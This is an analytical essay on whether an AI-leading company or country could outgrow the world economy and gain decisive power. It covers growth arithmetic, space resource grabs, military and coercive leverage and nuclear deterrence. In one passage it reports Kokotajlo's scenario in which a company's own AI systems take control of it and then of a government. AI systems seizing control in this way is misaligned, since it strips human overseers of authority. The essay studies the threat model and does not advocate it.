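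In this scenario, Israel earns a fortune by selling software, drug designs, video games and advice, and spends it on minerals and other materials from around the world. Meanwhile, it converts its factories to make robots. By the time the United States starts converting its own factories, Israel already has advanced factories producing robots in large numbers. Kokotajlo thinks progress might be a hundred times faster than normal, in which case six months would bring 50 years of normal progress.

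For Israel's economy to match the rest of the world's within six months, it would have to double 7.6 times, or about once every 24 days. If Israel sold services worth 5% of world output for those six months, it would earn about $3.2 trillion. Its share of the world's capital is worth roughly $2 trillion, so spending all of those earnings on machines would provide between one and two of the doublings, and its own factories would have to produce the rest.

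Davidson questioned why Israel would be the winner. Unless the AI company had more or less merged with the government, it would do business with many more foreign companies than Israeli ones, so Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself. Kokotajlo had assumed that the company and the government would cooperate closely, but he thought the company might manage alone by selling profitable products until its robot economy no longer needed customers.

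The same question applies to the United States. If no single company outgrows the rest of the world, it is unclear why American companies as a group would, since an American AI developer may gain more from working with ASML or TSMC than with most other American companies.

A small country does have one advantage over a company. It makes its own laws, so no other government can legally nationalise it.

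### Bargaining with companies the leader needs

An AI company with superhuman engineers would still progress faster with the machines and experience of existing manufacturers. Davidson's main example is ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the second-place AI company instead.

Being able to wait gets ASML a better deal with the leader. Suppose the two could earn 100 together, while the leader could earn 20 by building its own lithography machines and ASML could earn 30 by waiting. Cooperation then adds 50, and if they split this equally, ASML gets 55 and the leader 45. If the leader could sabotage the second-placed company, so that ASML earned nothing by waiting, ASML would get 40 and the leader 60. Davidson regards sabotage that holds back competitors for years as Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

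Kokotajlo thinks the leader could also get around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company, hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because companies like ASML keep secrets on offline computers and in employees' heads. He also expects replacing ASML to take many months even with its suppliers' help, because its factories contain many years' worth of the suppliers' output.

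A delay of that length could ruin the leader's plan. Losing two months of the nine-month race would cut its final capital from $512 trillion to $128 trillion, well short of the $400 trillion it needs. ASML therefore has the most leverage over a leader in a hurry, provided the leader needs more chips within those months than it has already bought.

Paying suppliers also slows the leader down, because it can't reinvest that money. If it keeps and reinvests a share r of its output, $1 trillion grows to 2^(9r) trillion dollars in nine months.

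| Share of output the company keeps | Capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| All | $512 trillion |
| 80% | $147 trillion |
| Two thirds | $64 trillion |
| Half | $23 trillion |

Foreign governments could slow the company in the same way by taxing what it makes on their soil. A tax of just over 4% of output would be enough to keep the company below $400 trillion. But the tax would only delay the company. Even if it kept just half its output, it would reach that level in a little over 17 months, as long as its lead lasted.

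Kokotajlo replies that the money wouldn't do the recipients much good, because the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself and refuse to sell anything that could help others compete with it. This is true only while the leader has no close competitor. ASML and foreign governments can buy from the second-placed company if it is also selling AI.

### Tight control and its risks

Davidson thinks a company would be better than a country at keeping its technology from spreading. A company's managers can turn down sales that would help others catch up, while a government has to stop many separate companies from making such sales.

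Control of an AI company can be very concentrated. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters and belong to a company set up by the seven co-founders. A separate trust will choose most of the directors. Neither will have a claim on the profits, so Anthropic could sell a lot of stock to outsiders without giving them control.

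Porcaro argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) that this could also make the company cheap to nationalise. The American government can take private property if it pays "just compensation". It might take only the shares that carry control, for far less than $1.4 trillion. Porcaro calls this a fairly novel legal approach and warns that judges might be sceptical and engineers might leave.

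Some other legal threats are probably too slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and didn't win a ruling that Google had broken the law until 2024. But an emergency seizure can happen overnight. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. An AI company whose capital doubled every month would lose most of its final output in a two-month interruption, even if it eventually won in court.

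Anthropic already warns investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company visibly outgrowing its own country would be at much greater risk of these reactions.

Kokotajlo answers that the company could take over the government. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he imagines this happening through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, usually after the company's own AI systems have taken control of it. In 2025 he added that the leading company could persuade the government to combine the country's AI computing power in one project to beat China, then quietly put its own managers or AI systems in charge.

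Controlling the American government would largely solve a company's problem of size, because the company would start with a quarter of world output and need 1.6 doublings instead of 8.6. But it would have gained most of that output through politics rather than growth.

### Cortés and the East India Company

Kokotajlo doesn't think a small actor needs to match the world's output. His favourite precedent is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés began with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population. Kokotajlo attributes Cortés's success to somewhat better weapons and a modest edge in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience of earlier conquests.

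Critics reply that smallpox caused much of the Aztec defeat by killing a large part of the population and throwing society into chaos. Kokotajlo points to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 without similar help from disease. After reading several histories of the conquests, he still held his original view.

Even if that explanation is right, Cortés won mainly by turning existing people and resources against the Aztec rulers, not by outgrowing them. Native allies made up about 98% of his army. An AI company that copied him would look for allies inside governments and armies rather than build factories. The case is evidence that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, but it has no bearing on whether such a group could grow large enough to dominate the world.

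The British East India Company is a closer precedent for a business. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal after his army's commander, Mir Jafar, secretly agreed to change sides. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which gave it a huge income that didn't come from trade. Parliament began to regulate the company more closely in 1773, and in 1858 the British government took over its Indian territories.

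## Unclaimed resources and making a lead permanent

The East India Company lost its territories to a government, but a leader can also lose its position when others catch up. A country that dominates the world economy through better technology keeps its advantage only while there is something better to invent. Once it reaches the physical limits of technology, its followers can keep copying until they reach the same limits. Every country then gets the same output from each unit of land, energy and minerals, so each country's share of world output depends on its share of those resources.

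Suppose a leader has 10% of the world's resources and gets 81 times as much output from each unit as everyone else does. It then produces 90% of world output, but its share falls back to 10% when the others catch up in technology.

A lead in resources doesn't have to erode like this, because a follower can copy a machine but not land. Davidson's second argument is that a country could therefore use a temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet. He mentions patents and the high seas, but patents usually expire after 20 years, and the high seas are tiny compared with space.

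Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Davidson suggests in the Forethought essay that capturing all the Sun's energy could multiply economic output by a billion, if there were enough raw materials. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that collecting 0.1% of the Sun's output and using it at 10% efficiency would supply more than a billion times the energy people use now.

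### Keeping a share and gaining one

If countries take space resources in proportion to the size of their economies, a country with 90% of world output gets 90% of the solar system's resources. This doesn't raise its share, but it keeps that share from falling when other countries catch up in technology. A country would first have to outgrow most of the world on Earth to lock in its dominance this way.

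If whoever reaches unclaimed resources first can take nearly all of them, a country with 60% of world output could end up with more than 90% of those resources. Davidson finds this plausible but leaves the question open. The countries with the other 40% of output would have strong reason to send their own machines, especially if they expected the winner to dominate them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer Russia as a precedent. Partly thanks to better weapons, it expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still holds most of that land after two changes of regime. This is good evidence that claims can last, but Russia has about 11% of the world's land and only about 2% of the world's output. Land matters little today because output depends more on people and know-how. It would matter much more if machines did all the work and every country had the same technology.

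Davidson thinks a country with more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly secure the resources beyond it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the Sun emits enough energy in under a minute to send a one-kilogram probe to each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. They also expect settled star systems to be easier to defend than to attack. The leader might still lose control of its settlements, since a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years.

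### When a head start decides the outcome

Suppose two countries, A and B, each send one unit of solar-powered industry into space, where it builds copies of itself. A starts two years before B. There is room for 1,000 units, and neither country can take a place the other occupies. While both are growing, the lag formula used earlier for technology gives the size of A's industry relative to B's.

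| Doubling time | A's size relative to B's | When the room runs out | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 times | 46 years | 57% to 43% |
| 1 year | 4 times | 9.6 years | 80% to 20% |
| 6 months | 16 times | 4.9 years | 94% to 6% |
| 1 month | B arrives too late | 10 months | 100% to 0% |

With monthly doubling, B could still enter if there were room for more than about 17 million units, the size A reaches in two years. But B's share would be only about one part in 17 million. More room would not increase a latecomer's share as long as the leader kept doubling.

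B can catch up if A has to slow down while resources are still unclaimed. If a treaty limited each country to 500 units, A would reach the limit after nine years and B after eleven, and they would end up equal. A shortage of some material would also help B. If it limited each country to adding 50 units a year, A's two-year head start would give it only 55% of the total.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts the end of exponential growth inside the solar system at the point where energy demand equals the Sun's total output. Reaching that point would take about 44 doublings of today's energy use, or 44 years with yearly doubling and less than four with monthly doubling.

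The head start needed also depends on starting size. If A has 60% of world output, B has 40%, and each sends industry to space in proportion to its output, A needs a head start of 2.6 doubling times to finish with 90%. That is more than two and a half years if space industry doubles every year, but 11 weeks if it doubles every month.

In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan Stone argues that the first country to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would have a large advantage. Stone estimates that a country starting four years later would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the first mover had spent $500 million. A rich country could easily find $40 billion, since four American technology companies expect to invest about 18 times that amount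 in 2026 alone, but building and launching the collectors in time would be harder.

One commenter replied that because a one-year delay would be decisive, no country with the technology would wait that long. Stone answered that a country might hide its activity, for example by passing it off as asteroid mining, but gave this only about a 20% chance of working and did not expect it to work for long. Another commenter thought the research would have to be larger than the Apollo programme, and so impossible to keep secret. A long head start would therefore probably have to come from a lead in technology.

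Davidson, commenting on the same post, doubted that space would add much. Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much solar energy as people use, so a country might be able to outgrow the others without leaving the planet. Space would then matter mainly for making its lead last.

### Rockets and self-copying machines

The United States has a much larger lead in space than in the economy as a whole. The first two rows of the table come from the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026), and the last from Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped*.

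| Measure, 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's launches | 55% | 28% |
| Share of objects launched | 87% | 8.4% |
| Mass put into orbit | 2,921 tons | 338 tons |

SpaceX accounts for much of the American lead in space launch. In the second quarter of 2026, it carried about two thirds of the mass launched worldwide, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). Only 12 countries have put an object into orbit with their own rockets. China first recovered the booster of an orbital rocket in 2026, 11 years after SpaceX did.

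If American and Chinese space industries grew at the same rate from these starting points, the United States would keep about 90% of their combined total. But most of what it launches is communications satellites, which can't build anything, and nobody has yet put a factory in space that can make more factories.

Philip Metzger and colleagues discuss how to build a self-replicating industry on the Moon in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016). The goal is "closure", the ability to make every part in space without supplies from Earth. They suggest starting with simpler equipment that can't fully copy itself and using each generation to build a more advanced one.

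How long rockets matter depends on closure, the share of each new factory's mass that space industry can make without supplies from Earth. If 1% still had to come from Earth, the mass the United States launched in 2025 would support at most about 290,000 tons of new industry a year, and space industry could grow only as fast as launches did. Once it could make the last 1% itself, the speed at which it copied factories would matter more than the number of rockets, and a country with excellent robots could overtake one with a larger fleet.

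Estimates of that speed differ widely. Stone expects a complete Dyson swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. A commenter, ignoring problems such as waste heat, calculated that a million tonnes of industry doubling every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years.

### Computing in orbit

Companies are already planning to move some computing into space. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, approved SpaceX's plan for a million data-centre satellites called Starmind. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC deferred its decision on part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

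Smith counts nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American. The OECD warns that the technology is largely unproven at scale and would pay off only if launches became much cheaper. SpaceX was still test-flying Starship, its largest rocket, in November, most recently on the 14th (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

Even the full plan would be tiny compared with Davidson's scenario. If each satellite used 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use about 0.5% as much power as humanity does now. Their owner could still gain experience running a large industry in space.

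### Scarce sites and the defence of claims

Some places in space are much better than others. Satellites in orbits that follow the line between day and night on Earth get almost continuous sunlight, and several companies want to put data centres there. China has filed plans with the UN's telecommunications agency for about 200,000 satellites in low orbits, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. The OECD notes that companies and governments sometimes make such filings just to reserve frequencies and orbits.

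Sunlight farther from Earth is harder to reserve. Stone points out that one country could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. Stone expects this to start a race towards the Sun, ending where the collectors become too hot to work. The country with the most heat-resistant design might then win even if it arrived late, so the first to arrive would need some way to defend its sunlight.

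MacAskill and Moorhouse think an established space industry would have the "upper ground", because anyone following it would first have to escape Earth's gravity. The leader might also try to trap its rivals on Earth by filling low orbits with debris. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse finds that this would be difficult. At today's debris levels, he expects about one fatal collision per two million launches. Even after a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, he expects about 78% of launches to get through.

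He estimates that making ordinary launches unfeasible without better shielding would take about a million tons of debris in the worst sizes and orbits. That is more than 300 times the mass the United States put into orbit in 2025. He worries somewhat more about a country that deliberately spreads huge amounts of fine debris after establishing a self-sufficient base beyond Earth. But shielding would help its rivals, and they would probably notice the launches in time to respond.

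### What space law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every country explore and use space. Article II bans countries from appropriating any part of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there, so a country can't avoid the ban by having a company make the claim.

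The treaty doesn't mention ownership of extracted materials. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they mine in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Some governments argue that these laws violate Article II, while others consider them compatible with it, according to the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025).

*Resource extraction in outer space* places the treaty between two models from the law of the sea. On the high seas, anyone may keep the fish they catch without owning the water. Minerals on the deep seabed are the common heritage of mankind, and an international authority manages them. If the fishing model applied in space, a company could mine an entire asteroid and own all the material without claiming the asteroid itself.

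Stone's view that it is currently legal to take over the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm is doubtful. Nobody objects to spacecraft running on sunlight, but a swarm that left almost no sunlight for others would interfere with their right to use space and might count as appropriation. No court has ruled on anything similar.

Countries are trying to clarify the rules. In April 2026, the American delegate told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that 61 countries had signed the Artemis Accords, American-led principles that support resource extraction. A United Nations working group hopes to agree on its own recommended principles by 2027. Its parent committee needs all 110 member states to agree, and in June 2026 it couldn't adopt the report on its meeting (Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*).

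None of this would physically stop a dominant country. The treaty has no court or police of its own, and any member can leave with a year's notice. A space industry that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold during that year. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if a resource grab clearly broke international law.

An agreement could also take effect only when it became necessary. *How to make the future better* gives the example of rules that start once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The space economy would then have to double about 6.6 times to match Earth's present economy. That would give governments more than six years to enforce the rules if it doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month.

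### Resistance and reassurance

Rivals are unlikely to watch passively. Damage's *China Hawks in Space* recounts how a member of Congress asked two space experts for the worst case if China won the race to mine space. Greg Autry replied that the United States would be "relegated to the backwater position for the rest of human history", and Michelle Hanlon said China could block American access to all of space. In March 2026 NASA announced a $20 billion plan for a permanent lunar outpost, which the Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes as an effort to beat China back to the Moon.

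Governments may prepare for conflict even when they want an agreement. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Davies, Francois and Polanco, 2026) models a government that helps its companies develop the ability to seize resources from others so that it can negotiate a more favourable treaty. A rival can't easily tell such preparations from plans to seize resources, and might attack first if frightened enough.

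Davidson thinks the leader might calm its rivals by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty. It could give the other countries one millionth of the Sun's output, which is about 2,200 times what Earth receives. That could make them all extremely rich while the leader kept 99.9999%. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a country could come to dominate the others this way without making any of them poorer.

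But wealth wouldn't protect those countries if the leader later changed its mind. They would be safer with enough resources to defend themselves. Stone guesses that in a war between two star systems, the defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's resources. If the same were true within the solar system, the other countries would together need about a sixth of its resources to be safe. A leader that let them have that much would still have five times their combined resources, but it would no longer have a decisive strategic advantage.

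## What economic size buys in military and coercive power

The guess that a defender needs a fifth of its attacker's resources depends on resources turning into military strength, which they do unevenly. A large economy can give a country power over others by paying for more weapons, producing better ones, or supplying things other countries can't do without.

### Paying for more weapons

In the Second World War, the larger economies won. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) puts the prewar GDP of the Allied great powers at 2.4 times that of Germany, Italy and Japan. The ratio fell to 2 in 1941, when Germany controlled France and had invaded the Soviet Union. By 1944 it had risen to 3.3, and American GDP was nearly twice its 1938 level. The Allied lead in weapons production was mostly wider than the lead in GDP. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies made about two and a half times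 as many rifles and combat aircraft as the Axis, three times as many machine guns, and five times as many tanks and warships.

Economic size took years to decide the Second World War. Germany and Japan kept winning until early 1942 because their forces fought better. Their leaders were counting on a quick victory over richer enemies. Harrison thinks the Axis forces would have gone on winning if the numbers had been equal. But the Allies survived long enough to mobilise, and they built up an advantage of about three to one in the west and the Pacific.

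Governments also differ in the share of output they can devote to war. At their peak in 1944, Germany and Japan spent about three quarters of theirs, while Italy never spent more than about a fifth. Italy's low share made little difference because its economy was much smaller than those of Britain and the United States. On the eastern front, the share mattered a great deal because the German and Soviet economies had been about equal before the war.

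The same arithmetic applies to a country that outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose its rivals unite and spend three quarters of their output on war, as Germany did. If the country's share of world output is S, it can match their military spending with a fraction 0.75(1 − S)/S of its own output.

| Leader's share of world output | Spending needed to match its rivals | Spending needed for a three-to-one advantage |
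|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% of its output | impossible |
| 60% | 50% | impossible |
| 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 8% | 25% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

A leader with 60% of world output could still face a hard war, but one with 99% could overwhelm everyone else with an ordinary peacetime defence budget. This comparison applies only to long wars, in which neither side can destroy the other at the start.

### When the larger economy loses

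By Maddison's estimates, China's economy in 1820 was more than six times the size of Britain's. Britain nevertheless defeated the Qing dynasty in the First Opium War (1839–42) with a force of at most about 20,000 men, and China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay an indemnity. Most of China's output was food for its nearly 400 million people, and the government collected too little tax to build a modern navy.

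Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that GDP is a misleading measure of power because it counts everything a country produces without deducting what the country needs to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley recommends measuring net resources instead, and roughly approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. This measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP alone.

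Multiplying GDP by GDP per capita matches the outcome of the Opium Wars better than GDP alone, but not well enough. On Maddison's figures, it reduces China's sixfold advantage over Britain in 1820 to about 2.2-fold, which still favours the side that lost. By 1870, ten years after China lost a second war to Britain and France, the measure puts Britain ahead by a factor of three. Steamships and better guns account for some of what the measure misses. Britain's aims were also limited, since it won trading rights and territory but didn't try to govern China.

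China's war with Japan after 1937 fits Beckley's argument better. China had the larger economy and three times the population of Japan and its colonies, but less than half the income per head, and its economy disintegrated under attack. Harrison found that this was typical of poor countries, whose farmers stopped supplying the cities once industry had nothing to sell them. The Soviet Union, the main exception, moved 44% of its output from civilian to military use in two years, partly by preventing farmers from withholding food.

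Beckley's substitute measure currently puts the United States ahead of China by a factor of about nine at market exchange rates, and by about 2.3 at purchasing-power parity, even though China's economy is larger by that standard. But dividing output by population is a sensible correction only while people do most of the work and consume most of what they make. In an economy run by robots, the equivalent correction would be to deduct the cost of powering and replacing the machines.

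### What a thirty-year lead is worth

According to Harrison, Germany made most weapons better than the United States did, but it still lost. However, its technology was at most a few years ahead, and Kokotajlo's argument is about leads of decades.

In 2019, Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 Elo points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. In chess, where the Elo system is used to rate players, a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in eleven. His example was the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910, where its tanks and bombers would face cavalry and flimsy early aeroplanes. He used this comparison to argue that a lead of months could be decisive once AI had sped up progress. In 2025, he suggested that a lead of 20 or perhaps 40 years could let a country as small as Israel defeat the United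 States. In his scenario, Israel is six months ahead, which would be equivalent to an even longer lead than that.

A critic objected that the German army would run out of fuel. Germany in 1939 had small reserves and depended on imports, and the Europe of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before its own economy collapsed, and then use the industry there. He thought that even if this failed, Germany could reorganise its economy in a year or two and then conquer the world. The critic still doubted that Germany could conquer even western Europe.

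This objection is strong against the thought experiment but weaker against a country that has grown into its lead, because that country would have built the mines, refineries and factories its weapons need. An AI developer with brilliant designs but few factories would be much more like the stranded German army. Kokotajlo's conversion of months into decades also works only if factories can produce the new weapons, and armies can test and learn to use them, a hundred times faster than usual.

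When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban's heavy weapons mostly dated from the Soviet war that had ended in 1989. Their government fell within about two months, but they fought on for 20 years and retook Kabul in 2021. Kokotajlo accepted that the United States had lost, though he wasn't sure what that implied about AGI.

The war in Afghanistan suggests that a technological lead is better at destroying an army than at controlling a population. The United States needed Afghan soldiers and police to hold the country, and it needed American voters to keep accepting the casualties and expense. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a ruler with millions of robot police, mass surveillance and reliable lie detectors. Such machines would remove the need for local recruits and greatly reduce the leading country's casualties. If they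 worked, Afghanistan would be a poor guide to what an AI-equipped power could do, but no one has yet used robots to control a country's population.

### Drones, interceptors and the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and, by Aschenbrenner's figures, 20,000 to 50,000 people. He expects a one- to three-year lead in superintelligence to have the same effect.

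The coalition had other advantages besides technology. It had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and it fought in open desert against badly trained troops. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the result came from new weapons combined with a large difference in skill. The coalition also had a modest aim, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. When the United States invaded Iraq itself in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks but then fought an insurgency for years while occupying the country.

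Aschenbrenner also forecasts that robot factories will let the leader win by sheer quantity, with "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Current production is far below these quantities, but that doesn't refute the forecast, which depends on superintelligence and automated factories.

Drone production is further along toward the forecast than production of ballistic missile interceptors. Ukrainian officials reported making more than two million drones in 2024 and said the country could make four million a year. Reaching two billion from two million would take ten doublings. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of its main Patriot interceptor in 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to increase production to 2,000 a year over seven years. That increase is less than two doublings, and reaching a million a year from 620 would take almost eleven.

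Recent wars have also shown how quickly a defender can use up its interceptors. Aschenbrenner cited Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported stopping 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles in 12 days. Israel reported stopping about 86% of those it tried to intercept. The United States reportedly used about a quarter of its stock of one advanced interceptor while helping to defend Israel.

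Cheap drones have so far helped the smaller economy at least as much as the larger one. Ukraine's GDP is about a tenth of Russia's, and drones have let it make up for shortages of artillery and soldiers. Both sides rely heavily on Chinese parts for their drones. If drones remain this important, China's factories might matter more in a war than America's lead in software, until the United States could automate its own production.

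### Threatening to cut off supplies

A country can also gain power by threatening to stop selling something. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger analysed such threats in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). The most a supplier can demand is roughly what the buyer would lose if the supply stopped. The fewer good alternative suppliers a buyer has, the more it would lose and the harder it is to refuse.

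Leverage rises disproportionately as a supplier approaches control of the whole market. A standard formula for demand shows why. If one country provides a share s of an input, and σ measures how easily other suppliers' versions can replace its own, losing that country multiplies the effective cost of the input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

| Supplier's share | Cost multiplied by, when substitution is hard (σ = 3) | Cost multiplied by, when it is easier (σ = 6) |
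|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.5 |

When substitution is hard, losing a supplier with 90% of the market raises costs 3.2-fold. Moving a tenth of purchases to other suppliers beforehand reduces that increase to 2.2-fold. Clayton and his colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security by diversifying a few key inputs, without breaking up world trade. They estimate that American leverage comes mainly from financial services and Chinese leverage from manufacturing.

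Rare earths show that restricting exports can win concessions but also drive buyers to other suppliers. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new export rule of its own. China thus won a concession from a country with a larger economy at market exchange rates. But after China cut off Japan's supplies during a dispute in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%.

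AGI could provide much more leverage than rare earths, since a country that ran its factories, hospitals and research on foreign AI would lose a lot if the supplier turned it off. The country would then have to switch to the next developer's model. If that model were a few months behind, the cut-off would be a nuisance when growth is slow, but if output doubled several times in those months, the model would be a poor substitute and the leader could demand far more. Owning chips and being able to run open-weight models itself would limit the country's losses in either case.

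Even a monopolist can't get everything it wants through economic pressure. A government won't give up its existence to avoid even a terrible recession. Sanctions have made Russia poorer than it would otherwise have been, but they haven't made it withdraw from Ukraine, and North Korea has kept testing missiles through 20 years of United Nations sanctions. China's willingness to trade with both countries is part of the reason. If one country produced 99% of world output, its targets would have no such partner, but they could still choose poverty over surrender, so the leader would need to be able to use force to dominate them completely.

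### Nuclear weapons and the limits of wealth

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised the most serious objection in a written exchange with Davidson about the Forethought essay. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist its enemies depended on the size and quality of its forces, and therefore on its population and economy. A second-strike capability breaks that connection, because nobody can safely force even a poor state to give up something vital if it can absorb an attack and still destroy its attacker's cities.

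Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and that the United States dominates neither country. If AI made the American economy even larger, Russia and North Korea could still make the same threats. Growth would therefore give the United States far less than the complete domination that Bostrom's definition requires.

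He explained the reasoning further in a 2026 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where he appeared alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. Following the Cold War theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy described disputes between nuclear powers as contests of resolve. The side that cares more will run a greater risk of nuclear war, and a government fighting for its survival cares more than one seeking to expand its influence. Nuclear powers can still compete and put pressure on one another, but they can demand only so much from one another.

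Russia is a better example than North Korea of nuclear weapons protecting a country. North Korea survived for more than half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, because it could shell Seoul and because China had fought to save it. Since 2022 the United States has armed Ukraine and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, but it has not sent its own troops to fight, largely for fear of nuclear war. Still, Russia's arsenal did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from occupying part of the Kursk region in August 2024, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response.

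Nuclear deterrence also wouldn't stop a country from outgrowing the rest of the world. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a fall in its share of world output from 10% to 1%, so a leader could come to produce almost all of that output despite having nuclear-armed rivals. It could then coerce most other countries, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. But it would not have a decisive strategic advantage while even one nuclear-armed rival could credibly refuse to obey.

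### Could a rich enough leader remove the deterrent?

Davidson agreed that his essay should have discussed this. He replied that an enormous economic advantage would bring an enormous technological one, which would probably let the leader eventually remove its rivals' second-strike capability. He called this speculative but noted that the scenario concerns the limits of technology, with machines that double in a month. Another reader suggested that a leader might escape the threat by moving most of its industry into space. That would protect its factories, but a government that cared about the billions of people still on Earth would be as vulnerable as before.

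Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to disarm a nuclear rival without serious losses. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also warns that a large lead could make a disarming first strike possible and leave the victim at the attacker's mercy within hours. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down whatever was launched.

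To destroy all the weapons, an attacker needs a near-perfect chance of destroying each one. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^110, or about 33%. With a 99.9% chance for each, it is still only about 90%.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the ocean is vast and noisy, that radar doesn't work through seawater, and that modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors, but the other side could use decoys, jamming and quieter boats. He cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. A single surviving submarine might carry up to 200 warheads.

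From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the episode shows that even a country with the world's second-largest military budget can fall behind for years in the contest between hiding submarines and finding them.

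AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers on land, since governments already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study. But Lalwani noted that the defender can respond with simple measures such as netting and decoys. A follower may therefore not need technology as good as the leader's to keep its weapons hidden, which matters for Davidson's reply.

### Missile defence and command systems

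A leader might instead shoot down the missiles that survive its attack, and a larger economy would help it pay for that defense even without a technological breakthrough. Winter-Levy cited a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, or about 0.5% of American GDP a year, for an American shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. If a shield against Russia cost 50 times as much, it would take more than a quarter of American GDP today, but only half a percent if the economy were 50 times larger.

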